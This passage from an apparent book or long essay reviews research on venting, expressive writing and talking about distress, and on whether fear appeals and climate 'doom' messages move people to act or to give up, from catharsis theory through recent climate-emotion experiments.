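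The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Aesthetics* sets out rival readings of *katharsis*. Richard Janko thinks tragedy reduces excessive pity and fear to the right amount. Martha Nussbaum thinks *katharsis* means clarification, which gives spectators a clearer view of the human condition. Jonathan Lear thinks it consoles spectators, who imagine the worst and find that a person can still behave with dignity in a world that makes sense. The encyclopedia suggests a more modest reading, in which Aristotle may only have meant that tragedy lets audiences scream and weep aloud, as Greek audiences did. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Aristotle's Aesthetics*, a few scholars doubt that Aristotle wrote the *katharsis* clause.

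If despair is something to purge, a good cry is enough for Dora, but if Nussbaum or Lear is right, crying helps only if it leads her to understand something new. Theatre audiences also have an advantage over her, because the play ends and they know that nobody is really going to die.

The best-known defender of the purge, Jakob Bernays, was the uncle of Sigmund Freud's wife. Freud and another Viennese doctor, Josef Breuer, turned the idea into a treatment. In *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), they described patients with paralyses, pains and tics that seemed to have no physical cause. Under hypnosis, the patients recalled the event that had set off a symptom, felt the original emotion again and put it into words. Breuer and Freud reported that the symptom then disappeared at once and for good. They thought an emotion stays attached to a memory if the person never reacts to the event. They believed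 tears or revenge discharge the emotion, and words do so almost as well. As evidence they offered everyday phrases such as "to cry oneself out" and "blow off steam".

Breuer and Freud knew that patients might have recovered simply because they expected to. They argued that Breuer's first case, in 1881, came before anyone was thinking about suggestion, and that the recovery had surprised him. But this was one patient, Bertha Pappenheim, who entered a sanatorium soon after Breuer's treatment ended.

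Breuer and Freud described a second way of getting over a shock, which popular psychology has mostly forgotten. Someone who remembers an accident also remembers being rescued and knows they are now safe, which corrects the memory of the accident. Someone who has been humiliated gets the facts straight and remembers their own worth. The emotion can fade without an outburst because the person thinks differently about what happened.

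### Hitting a punching bag

The idea that voicing a feeling relieves it became common advice. Brad Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002) quotes a Missouri billboard that read "Hit a Pillow, Hit a Wall, But Don't Hit Your Kids!" Psychologists have tested the idea mostly on anger. In a 1959 experiment, people were insulted, and those who then hammered nails for ten minutes were more hostile toward the person who had insulted them than those who didn't.

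Bushman had 600 students write a short essay on abortion and gave each of them a harsh review, supposedly by another student, that included the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" He then divided them at random into three equal groups. One group hit a punching bag while thinking about the reviewer, whose supposed photograph was on a screen. Another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the third sat quietly for two minutes. Afterwards, all the students rated their anger and played a game in which they could blast the reviewer with loud noise.

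The students who hit the bag while thinking about the reviewer were the angriest. They averaged 30 on an anger scale from 15 to 75, compared with 27 for those who thought about fitness instead and 26 for those who sat still. They also gave the reviewer more noise than the students who sat still did (d = 0.30). These differences are small, and the students were on average only a little angry, but if venting worked, the group thinking about the reviewer should have been the calmest.

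Bushman concluded that venting feeds anger, but his design leaves some doubt about whether hitting the bag or thinking about the reviewer was responsible, because no group sat still and thought about the reviewer. The students who hit the bag while thinking about fitness were not significantly angrier than those who sat quietly, even though they hit it more often than the students who were thinking about the reviewer. So most of the harm may have come from dwelling on the insult.

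Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities such as meditation, relaxation and yoga reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that raise the heart rate made no difference on average (0.02). Jogging made people angrier and ball games made them less angry. Kjærvik and Bushman tentatively suggest this may be because jogging is boring and ball games are playful.

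Most of the arousing activities in the review were exercise, so it doesn't prove that venting fails. Only 7 of the 146 results for these activities come from punching or kicking an object, and on average those show a slight fall in anger that could be due to chance. The evidence against jogging as a way to reduce anger is stronger. The benefit of calming down may be smaller than it looks. It was 0.68 when participants rated themselves but only 0.10 when somebody else, such as a teacher or parent, rated them. For people whom the experimenters had deliberately provoked, it was 0.22, with a margin of error that just reached zero.

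Despair also differs from anger, which speeds up the heart and pushes people towards whatever provoked them. The Polish interviewees who despaired about the climate described paralysis and resignation. A breathing exercise that slows a racing heart may do nothing for someone in that state, and there is little reason to think that shouting would make them worse. The finding about dwelling is the most likely to apply to despair, because people in a low mood also feel worse when they dwell on its causes. Calming people's anger may even lead them to do less for the environment. *Emotions and distress in response to the climate crisis*, a thesis from the University of Southampton, found that people who were angrier about the environment did more to protect it, partly because they coped by tackling the problem.

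### Writing it down

The best evidence that expressing feelings helps comes from studies using a method that the psychologist James Pennebaker developed in the 1980s. Participants write about the most upsetting experience of their lives, or another stressful event, for 15 to 30 minutes a day over several days. They ignore spelling and grammar, and the researchers promise to keep the text private. A comparison group writes about something trivial, as *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits* explains. Weeks or months later, the researchers compare the two groups' health and mood.

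Joshua Smyth's early meta-analysis of 13 expressive writing studies found an average benefit of d = 0.47, which *The Utility of Verbal Therapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients and Survivors* cites as a strong effect. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 studies put the benefit at about 0.15. At Smyth's figure, a randomly chosen writer would be doing better than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 63 times in 100, compared with about 54 at Frattaroli's. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* describes a later meta-analysis that found no significant long-term effect on depressive symptoms, although more sessions and a more specific topic produced larger effects.

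*The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* describes an experiment by Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues that compared writing with rumination more directly. Some students wrote about their worst experience, and others thought about theirs for the same amount of time. Four weeks later, the writers reported higher life satisfaction, better mental health and fewer physical symptoms than the thinkers. The groups had only about twenty students each, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But both groups went over the same kind of painful memory, which suggests that how people do this matters as much as whether they do. Writing requires people to start somewhere and move on to the next sentence, which may keep them from repeating the same thoughts.

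Researchers still disagree about why writing would help. *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress* lists several proposals, including that writers stop holding the emotion back, gradually get used to it, or reorganise their thoughts about the event. These correspond roughly to the two routes in Breuer and Freud.

People who despair about the future may benefit less from writing about it than people who have been through something terrible. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* (2026), a systematic review, found the most consistent benefits for depressive and post-traumatic symptoms, while anxiety was harder to reduce. In one of the studies it covers, the average depression score fell from 3.93 to 3.03, but the average anxiety score only fell from 7.39 to 7.32. One possible reason is that a nurse writing about a patient's death knows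 what happened, while someone writing about a possible flood doesn't know whether it will come and keeps hearing new forecasts.

### Telling other people

Most people talk about their feelings instead of writing them down. The Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé found that people share 80 to 95 per cent of their emotional experiences with someone, usually more than once and often with several people. The stronger the emotion, the more they talk about it. Listeners moved by the story tend to pass it on.

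Rimé and his colleagues repeatedly failed to find that talking about an upsetting event makes people less upset when they recall it later. When they asked some people to talk about such an event and others to talk about something trivial, the first group said the conversation had done them more good, but the memory went on upsetting them about as much. Those who confided also felt closer to their listeners. This comfort and closeness explain why nearly everybody believes in letting feelings out, and why people can feel better about their friends after talking about the end of the world but remain just as upset about it.

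Talking about despair can help a person recover if the conversation goes beyond the feeling. A friend who says "how awful" gives Dora comfort. If the friend also mentions that the council turned down every streetlight request last year because it had no electrician, and that it has since hired one, Dora has a reason to change her mind.

### What helps people who are distressed about the climate?

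In *A glimmer of hope*, Zeier, Lange and colleagues (2025) had people read a text about biodiversity loss and then choose how long to spend on a tedious task that earned donations for an environmental organisation. In two exploratory studies, people who did more of the task became more hopeful and less afraid. But they also spent longer on it, and fear fades with time anyway, so the task itself may not explain the drop in fear.

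The researchers therefore ran a third study with a fixed time limit. Everyone did the task, but only half of them earned donations by doing it. Hope rose more in that half, while fear and guilt fell by similar amounts in both groups. Acting for the environment therefore seems to increase hope without relieving fear or guilt any further. That may help campaigners, because volunteers who are still worried have a reason to come back.

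In *Identifying coping strategies that regulate negative climate emotions without reducing pro-environmental behavior* (2026), Dreissigacker, Michal and colleagues showed 313 people a distressing film about the climate and randomly assigned them to cope by distracting themselves, accepting their emotions or looking for meaning. Meaning-focused coping includes recalling why the problem matters to you or noticing that other people are working on it too. Participants could then do a number-checking task that took time and effort but helped the environment, the same kind of task as in the British study of ten emotions.

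Distress fell in all three groups, most among the people who distracted themselves. Those who looked for meaning had more positive feelings and were the most likely to do the task, even after the researchers allowed for how upset people still were. Participants who were more upset after coping were also more likely to do the task, so the strategy that relieves distress most may not be the best one for encouraging action.

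This supports *Coping with Climate Change among Young People* (2024), a book chapter that recommends meaning-focused coping and "constructive hope". But the experiment had no group without a coping strategy, so we can't tell whether looking for meaning made people act more or whether acceptance and distraction made them act less. Distress may also have fallen partly because the film's effect wore off, as happened with fear and guilt in Zeier and colleagues' third study. Like most such experiments, it also didn't measure what people did the following month.

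### Climate cafés, grief circles and Deep Adaptation

Outside the laboratory, people hold gatherings based on the idea that despair needs an outlet. At a climate café, strangers talk over tea about how the climate crisis makes them feel. Many borrow their format from death cafés, where people talk about dying, and they ask participants not to give advice or plan campaigns. Grief circles are similar but often more ritualised, with a facilitator, candles or silence, and participants mourn a species or landscape much as they would a relative. The Good Grief Network, an American organisation, runs a ten-step programme that borrows from Alcoholics Anonymous.

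Joanna Macy, an American Buddhist scholar and anti-nuclear activist who died in 2025, began running despair workshops in the late 1970s. She thought that people numb themselves to avoid their pain about the world, and that this also takes away their energy to act. Her method, the Work That Reconnects, has four stages. Participants say what they are grateful for, express their pain for the world, look at their situation in a new way, and plan what they will do. The second stage resembles catharsis in the popular sense. The third resembles Breuer and Freud's second route and the meaning-focused coping that did best in the 2026 experiment. A climate café that forbids planning stops at roughly the end of her second stage.

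"Deep Adaptation" goes further towards fatalism. Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, published the paper himself in 2018 after a journal's reviewers had asked for major changes. He argued that climate change would soon cause society to collapse and that it was too late to prevent this. He asked readers what they most wanted to keep, what they should give up to avoid making matters worse, and what old ways of living they could bring back. Critics, including climate researchers, said he had misread the science, particularly on Arctic methane.

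Bendell is a doomist, then, but he doesn't think action is useless. A resident of the river town who was certain the levee would never go up could be a fatalist about the flood and still carry her photographs upstairs, find out which neighbours can't swim and buy a boat. But if she is wrong about the levee, Vera has lost a signature that might have helped get it built.

Evidence on whether these practices work is thin. Researchers have mostly interviewed participants or given them questionnaires at the beginning and end. Participants commonly say they feel less alone, which fits Rimé's findings, and many say they feel readier to act. But they chose to attend, and those who found it unbearable had probably left before the second questionnaire. A fall in distress also proves little, because fear and guilt fell even among people who only did a dull task. A fair trial would randomly assign people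 to attend or to stay on a waiting list, then compare what the two groups had done six months later.

### Telling release from fatalism

Suppose Dora joins a weekly group at the town library to talk about the river. A good cry and an hour of co-rumination can both be moving, so she can't tell whether the meetings are helping her by how moving they are. Researchers have not validated a test for this, but the studies suggest what to look for.

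She can ask whether the feeling ends. The Polish interviewees' paralysing moods lifted within hours or days, so a mood that hasn't shifted after several Thursdays is a bad sign. Relief alone is weak evidence that voicing despair helps, because distraction also brings relief. Some of the people who keep working stay sad, so it makes more sense for her to watch for paralysis than for sadness.

A better sign is that she can name something she thinks now that she didn't think before, such as "they've hired an electrician" or "we can't save the cottages, but we can save the people in them". If every meeting goes over the same refusals and reaches the same verdict, the group is probably ruminating. But a new thought can also make her more fatalistic, for example if she has learned from the others that nobody in power ever listens.

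Dora should also compare what she does between meetings with what she did before she joined, because a group full of people who already campaigned will look effective even if it changes nobody. The action should be specific, such as joining the sandbag rota or checking on a neighbour, but it needn't be aimed at stopping the flood. A tired volunteer who takes a month off hasn't become a fatalist, but someone who attends every week for a year and does nothing else may have. If Dora goes home from a meeting still gloomy about the river but fills in the form for the streetlight, the talking has probably done her some good, even if she expects the council to refuse.

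## Do frightening messages move people to act or make them give up?

Dora lost hope because the council refused her three times. People who despair about the climate or nuclear war mostly do so because of something they read or heard, often from someone trying to spur them to act. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to persuade people to act against it. They have tested hundreds of these since the 1950s, mainly on subjects such as smoking, driving and disease, and on average the messages work modestly well. In experiments on climate messages, the results differ depending on whether the researchers asked people to believe something, share it, support a policy or do some work.

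### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The best-known explanation of why fear appeals sometimes fail is the Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Earlier theories could explain why frightening messages usually persuade people, but not why some have the opposite effect. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) describes the response to a frightening message as a sequence of judgements. For example, the river town's engineer might put a leaflet about flooding through every door.

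1. The reader judges the threat. How bad would a flood be, and how likely is it to reach this house? If the answer to either is "not very", the leaflet goes in the recycling and nothing more happens.
2. If the threat seems serious, the reader becomes afraid and judges efficacy. Do sandbags keep the water out, and could I fill enough of them? If the leaflet doesn't say, the reader falls back on past experience.
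3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, the reader tries to control the danger and orders sandbags.
4. If the threat outweighs efficacy, the reader tries to control the fear. They avoid the subject, tell themselves the river never comes that far, or decide that the engineer is trying to manipulate them.

In this model, the threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or with their own fear. Witte's example of a message that failed at the first step is the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the American government said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but most people ignored the advice because they assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

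Governments can also talk about the threat when people want to hear about efficacy. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, several European governments reassured people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, only 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

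Witte uses the term "critical point" for the level of threat at which people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear. People who are confident in the remedy never reach that point, so more fear makes them do more. People with no confidence in the remedy reach it at once. People with some confidence do more as the threat grows, until the threat suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up.

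This is much like the tipping point in rational fatalism, but the two kinds of fatalist would behave differently afterwards. The rational fatalist has concluded that caution won't help and may be calm about it, so has no reason to avoid the news, whereas Witte's reader would probably avoid it to stop feeling scared.

The model's main weakness is that threat and efficacy have no common unit, so nobody can say in advance how frightening a leaflet has to be before a particular audience gives up. When a campaign fails, it is easy to blame low efficacy afterwards. Witte acknowledged in 1995 that researchers had not yet explored the critical point. The model does, however, put Mann's complaint about doomism in precise terms. A message that says "it is too late" maximizes the threat and tells people that no remedy works.

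### Do fear appeals backfire?

Health campaigners disagree about whether to frighten people. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective, and researchers have published arguments on both sides for decades.

The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), found that frightening messages on average moved people towards the advice they were given. It pooled 127 papers with 27,372 participants. In each experiment, one group got a frightening message and another got a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, which means that a randomly chosen person from the frightened group would be closer to following the advice than one from the other group about 58 times in 100.

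Tannenbaum and colleagues also sorted the studies by message, recommended action and audience, and found no category in which frightening people did significantly worse than not frightening them. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had a larger effect (0.43) than messages that didn't (0.21). These results support a mild version of Witte's model, in which efficacy helps, but contradict a strict version, in which fear without efficacy does harm.

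An average can hide harm to some people. One of the pooled studies, from 1966, gave smokers a frightening message about lung cancer, and they became much less likely to have a chest X-ray (d = −1.57). That looks like Witte's fear control, since skipping the X-ray let them avoid possible bad news. But the comparison included only 52 smokers, and results this bad were unusual.

Campaigners seem to gain little by going from "this is serious" to "this is the end." In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, moderately and very frightening messages worked about equally well (a difference of −0.05). But the margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could still bring a useful gain or do real damage.

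Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were much more cautious about fear appeals. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, which left six studies. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

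The two reviews agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that fear works best when people believe in the remedy, and they differ mainly over what fear does without that belief. Six studies are too few to distinguish a small benefit from none. Also, people may already believe in a remedy that the message doesn't mention. Someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus probably knows already that there is a vaccine and where to get it, so the leaflet can work without saying so.

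### Which kind of reassurance helps?

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined whether fear appeals work better when they tell people that the recommended action is effective or that they can carry it out. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counting only effects on intentions and behaviour. Appeals that said the action is effective had an effect size of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without).

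One possible reason is that most people already know they can get vaccinated or use a condom but are unsure whether it will protect them. The finding is tentative because only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of information independently. If it holds for the flood leaflet, the engineer should use her limited space to show that sandbags keep the water out.

Bigsby and Albarracín also separated messages that didn't mention efficacy from messages that undermined it, which are the closest to warnings of doom. In 17 comparisons where the frightening message also cast doubt on the remedy, people still moved towards the advice, with an effect of 0.23. When the message suggested that people would struggle to follow the advice, the effect was 0.09, which could be chance. Neither kind of discouragement made fear appeals backfire on average, but the doubts were mild. One message said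 that people can catch HIV even while using a condom, which is a much weaker claim than that condoms are useless.

### Why health results may not carry over

Of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, 202 concerned health and only 13 concerned the environment or society. It is harder to persuade people that the remedy works for climate than for health, because one person's choices barely change the climate. Fear appeals were about twice as effective for things people do once, such as having an injection (effect size 0.43), as for things they must keep doing (0.21). Most of what climate campaigners ask for, such as eating less meat or going to meetings, has to be kept up.

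The two reviews give different estimates for frightening messages about the environment. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24, with a margin of error that extended almost down to zero. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.06, but they left out attitudes. That may explain the gap if these messages change what people think more than what they plan to do.

Few of the health studies measured behavior either. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and vaccination rates did not differ between the two groups.

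Most experiments also show the message only once, which makes them a poor guide to the effects of years of warnings. Three of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, from the 1960s and 1970s, compared one exposure with several. The frightening message did worse with repetition in all three. In one, its effect fell from 0.37 after a single exposure to 0.10 after several. In another, it was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. In the third, the message did badly after one exposure and slightly worse after more. Each drop could easily be chance, since none of these comparisons had more than about 60 people. Still, the results fit the evidence that repeated headlines gradually upset people less, and they give campaigners no reason to expect the effect of fear to build up.

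### Optimistic, pessimistic and fatalistic endings

Three American experiments tested whether a climate message should end in hope or gloom. In the first, 200 people read the same text with either an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. In the second, 449 people watched versions of a video that differed only in the last six seconds, then read one of the two written endings. The pessimistic ending warned readers but said things could still turn around.

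People who got the pessimistic ending found the message more emotionally intense and rated the risk from global warming about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, although in the first experiment the difference in risk ratings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These results support Thunberg's side, at least on how seriously people take the problem.

The third experiment came closer to Mann's question. The researchers recruited 1,115 people from a nationally representative panel and added a fatalistic ending saying it was too late. They asked how much people agreed that their own actions influence climate change, and the answers were practically the same after all three endings.

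The researchers nevertheless concluded that gloomy endings strengthen people's belief that their actions matter. They reasoned that gloomy endings made the message more intense, and that people who found it more intense held this belief more strongly. But if intensity had caused the belief, it should have been stronger in the groups given gloomy endings, unless something else offset the effect. More likely, people who already care about the climate are both easier to move and more confident that their actions matter.

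The experiment doesn't show that fatalistic messages are harmless either. Readers rated the fatalistic ending only about a fifth of a standard deviation gloomier than the pessimistic one, so many may not have noticed that it left no hope. The groups were also too small to rule out a change as slight as the one Hayes and Clerk's essay about the coronavirus produced. But the experiment does make it unlikely that a single fatalistic paragraph destroys people's belief in their own influence.

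### Doom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a doom message alongside ten other interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The message said that climate change was happening much more quickly than scientists had thought, and told readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". This wording closely follows the opening of "The Uninhabitable Earth", the Wallace-Wells article that Mann attacked in 2017, so the experiment is close to a direct test of the writing that Wallace-Wells and Mann were arguing about.

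A comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then rated statements about climate change, rated their support for nine policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a post about climate change on social media. Finally, they could do the same dull number-checking task as in the British study of ten emotions, planting one tree for each page they completed, up to eight.

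The doom message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention, but it also reduced the number of trees people planted. Thunberg's side could cite the increase in sharing, and Mann's side the drop in tree planting.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that frightened people may have thought planting a tree was futile, as the theory of learned helplessness would predict. But some of the apparent loss of effort was probably impatience. The interventions that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, and the task came at the end of a study that people expected to last 15 minutes. One intervention asked people to write to a child who would read the letter in 2055, describing what they were doing to protect the planet. Another invited people to join others in cutting emissions and then asked 15 questions about the invitation. Neither is a doom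 message, yet both reduced planting. The comparison group had to spend only ten seconds reading Dickens. When the researchers adjusted for time, some interventions still reduced planting, but five others now increased it.

The doom message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet it made even people who generally didn't believe in climate change more willing to share the post, which said that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut the emissions from a person's food by 60 per cent. Perhaps sceptics didn't mind passing on a tip about food but resented pressure to accept a tax.

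This result about sceptics calls for some caution because the researchers hadn't asked people what they believed before the message and had to estimate it from their answers afterwards. Sceptics were also a minority, since average belief was 85.7. The backfire may hardly matter for most of the people a climate campaign reaches, but it is a bigger risk for a campaign that needs sceptics' votes.

In a related study, researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict the interventions' effects in the United States. Academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effect on tree planting better than a simple rule such as "nothing will work". This should lower confidence in intuitive predictions about how messages of doom affect effort.

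### Do the feelings cause the action?

*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* analysed answers from 5,167 people who reported their emotions before and after reading the doom message. Anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt all rose. People who felt more of these emotions believed more strongly in climate change, supported more policies, were more willing to share the post and did more for the environment online. More indifferent people did less, and indifference predicted this better than helplessness did.

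This result is compatible with the finding that the same message reduced tree planting, because the two come from different comparisons. The megastudy compared people who read the message with people who read Dickens. The later analysis compared readers of the message with one another, and those who became most upset may have cared most to begin with. If so, they would probably have planted more trees whatever they had read.

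An experiment can test this by making a randomly chosen group of people feel worse and seeing whether they then plan to do more. *Experimental Tests of an Affective Pathway to Pro-Environmental Intentions* (2026) reports eight such experiments with 819 people in all, most of them conducted on students in Salzburg. Some participants read about the damage climate change will do, such as a rise of several metres in sea level within 300 years. Others read neutral facts, such as that water covers about 70 per cent of the Earth's surface. Reading about the damage made people feel worse but didn't change their intentions to save energy, travel differently or shop more carefully.

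In a further experiment with 135 people, some were told to deepen their feelings while they read and others to suppress them. Deepening made people feel worse without significantly raising their intentions to act. These studies are small, and the facts were less lurid than those in "The Uninhabitable Earth". But most of the eight datasets had gone unpublished for up to a decade, so including them helps offset journals' preference for studies that find an effect. If distress strongly drove people to act, experiments like these should have detected it.

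### Hopeful messages

Campaigners who distrust fear often recommend hope. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023), a meta-analysis of 46 studies, found that on average hopeful people did slightly more about climate change or were slightly more willing to (r = 0.18). But the link depended heavily on what they hoped for. Hope about actions they could take themselves, like Vera's hope of getting enough signatures, had a correlation of 0.40 with engagement, which here covers everything from seeking information to campaigning. Hope that climate change would turn out not to be a problem, like a neighbour's hope that the engineer has exaggerated, had a correlation of −0.40.

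These correlations don't show that giving people hope makes them act. In the 24 studies that tried to raise hope, engagement increased by only d = 0.08. The most common approach was to tell people that society can still solve the problem, for example by describing solar panels or new laws. These messages had an effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Two messages about what readers themselves could achieve had a somewhat larger effect (0.18), though that could also be chance.

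The messages raised hope by about 0.31, but apart from one unusual study, those that raised hope more did not raise engagement more. Hope may therefore be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. The largest effect, 0.49, came from two longer experiences, such as a training programme or a computer simulation. At least one of these compared participants only with themselves beforehand, so the figure may be inflated, but it is plausible that people learn more about what they can do from practice than from reading a paragraph.

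Three studies compared two messages about the same future. One said that conditions could stay as they are if people act, and the other said how much worse they would get if people don't. The reassuring message did slightly worse (−0.19). Because every group received a message, the result may mean that reassurance weakens people's resolve or that the threat strengthens it.

Most of these experiments also measured engagement immediately, and only three measured it again later. Defenders of hope often say it keeps volunteers going through years of disappointment, which a ten-minute experiment can't test.

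### Warning people about doom

Another approach is to prepare people for doom messages without changing the messages themselves. Psychological inoculation, named after vaccination, warns people that somebody may try to manipulate them and shows them weakened examples so that they recognise the manipulation later. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) tested this on 521 British adults in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*.

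Researchers randomly assigned people to watch either a short video about emotional manipulation in headlines or a video about drawing. The first video gave examples such as a picture of a sad child used to lure viewers, then showed a headline that replaced "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse" and explained that such a headline might make people feel hopeless. Everyone then scrolled through an imitation social media feed with four doom headlines, four standard climate headlines and four on other subjects. They could like, dislike, share, comment on or flag each one. Afterwards, they rated how manipulative the climate headlines were and said how often they intended to do nine things that reduce emissions.

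| | Drawing video | Warning video |
|---|---|---|
| Standard headlines, manipulativeness (1 to 7) | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| Doom headlines, manipulativeness (1 to 7) | 4.40 | 5.34 |
| Dislikes of doom headlines | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Flags on doom headlines | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Shares of doom headlines | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Intentions to reduce emissions (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.32 |

People found doom headlines more manipulative than standard ones even without the warning. The warning almost doubled the gap, from 1.09 to 2.01 points (d = 0.68), without making people more suspicious of ordinary climate news. It worked about equally well on the left and the right. People who had seen it disliked and flagged doom headlines more often and shared them slightly less, though the difference in sharing was not very certain. Likes and comments didn't change.

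An effect of 0.68 is large for this kind of research, but part of it may come from the video teaching people the answer shortly before the test. The video presented "climate apocalypse" as an example of manipulation, and the researchers then asked how manipulative similar headlines were. The dislikes and flags are better evidence because people used them without being prompted to look for manipulation.

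O'Boyle and colleagues found that people who rated the doom headlines as more manipulative intended to do less for the climate. Each extra point on the seven-point manipulativeness scale went with intentions 0.13 points lower, a correlation of about −0.3. From this they argue that doom in the media could harm climate action and that campaigners should reconsider it.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the researchers randomised only the warning. Everyone saw the same doom headlines, so there was no comparison group that didn't see them. The correlation could instead come from politics. Right-leaning participants who hadn't seen the warning rated standard climate headlines as manipulative as left-leaning ones rated doom headlines (about 4 in each case). People who distrust climate news probably also intend to do less about the climate, whatever the headline says.

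The randomised part of the study gives a reason to doubt the claim. The warning raised the perceived manipulativeness of doom headlines by 0.94 points. If seeing manipulation lowered people's intentions, as the correlation suggests, they should have fallen by about 0.12. They rose by 0.04, a change small enough to be chance. The warning may also have had an encouraging effect that offset the fall, but the simpler explanation is that thinking a headline manipulative doesn't by itself put people off acting.

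Witte's model also raises a concern about inoculation. In the model, feeling that a message is manipulative is one of the ways people protect themselves from fear, so a resident who has learned to distrust alarming language may dismiss the engineer's leaflet along with doomsayers' predictions. Reassuringly, the British participants did not become more suspicious of standard headlines, but the researchers didn't test a headline that was both alarming and accurate.

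### Belief, sharing, policy and effort

Frightening messages carry little risk of lowering belief or concern and may raise them slightly. Pessimistic endings made Americans rate the danger slightly higher, and none of the interventions in the megastudy lowered average belief in climate change. The most effective one made the danger feel close by describing recent disasters in participants' own regions and asking them to write about what climate change would do to their families and communities. It raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100, and by more among people who were unsure. This exercise is also frightening, but it draws on events people may remember, such as a flood, rather than the end of the world.

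Doom messages have increased people's willingness to share more than anything else anyone has tested on this scale. But sharing takes the least effort of the outcomes measured, and people only had to say that they were willing. The post also contained a practical suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have shared the doom message itself. A campaign might reasonably use an alarming text to get attention and then give people something useful to send to their friends.

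Support for policies depends more on the audience. The letter to a child raised support most, by 2.6 points, and worked on people with almost any level of belief. Accounts of successful campaigns, including the recovery of the ozone layer that Mann mentions in his talks, also raised support, mainly among people who were already at least moderately convinced. Alarm reduced support among doubters, so a grim talk is probably riskier with sceptical councillors whose votes the speaker needs than with worried students.

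The evidence is weakest on whether messages get people to make an effort. In the megastudy, no message got people to plant more trees than a page of Dickens did, until the researchers allowed for the time each message took. Five messages then did better, most of them short and undramatic, such as a statement that 99 per cent of climate scientists agree. Only five of the 46 studies of hope observed what people did instead of asking them. Tree planting in an online survey is also a poor stand-in for what Vera wants from her neighbours, which is to give up several Saturdays and then turn up when the council votes. The closest evidence comes from Peters and colleagues, who found that fear changed behaviour only when people believed in the remedy. If that holds for floods, an alarming leaflet is more likely to bring people to the vote when it explains how a higher levee would keep the water out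 and gives the date.

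## What did warnings of nuclear war and overpopulation do to the public?

Scientists, campaigners and film-makers warned the public about nuclear war for forty years, and two bestselling books, published in 1968 and 1972, warned about overpopulation. Both sets of warnings lasted far longer than any experiment, long enough to show whether alarmed people marched, voted or went quiet, and what governments did in the meantime.

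### Did fear of the bomb silence people?

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied survivors of Hiroshima, then asked why other Americans seemed so untroubled by weapons that could kill them all. His answer was psychic numbing, which he defined in a 2022 conversation with the writer James Carroll as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". He thought people recoil from the thought of destruction on a scale they have never experienced, and that authorities often encourage this.

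Anti-nuclear speakers, led by the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott, used to describe what a small warhead would do to the place where the audience was sitting. Insiders called these speeches "bombing runs". By 1984 the director of Caldicott's own organisation thought their time had passed, because a listener had interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" In *Scared stiff*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1986, Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti guessed that such speeches energised the committed and roused the apathetic, but made people who were already numb even more numb. They called this a wager, since almost nobody had run experiments on audiences that were already terrified.

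Psychic numbing is hard to detect in polls because a person numbed by terror and a person who rarely thinks about the threat will both say they don't worry much.

### The Freeze

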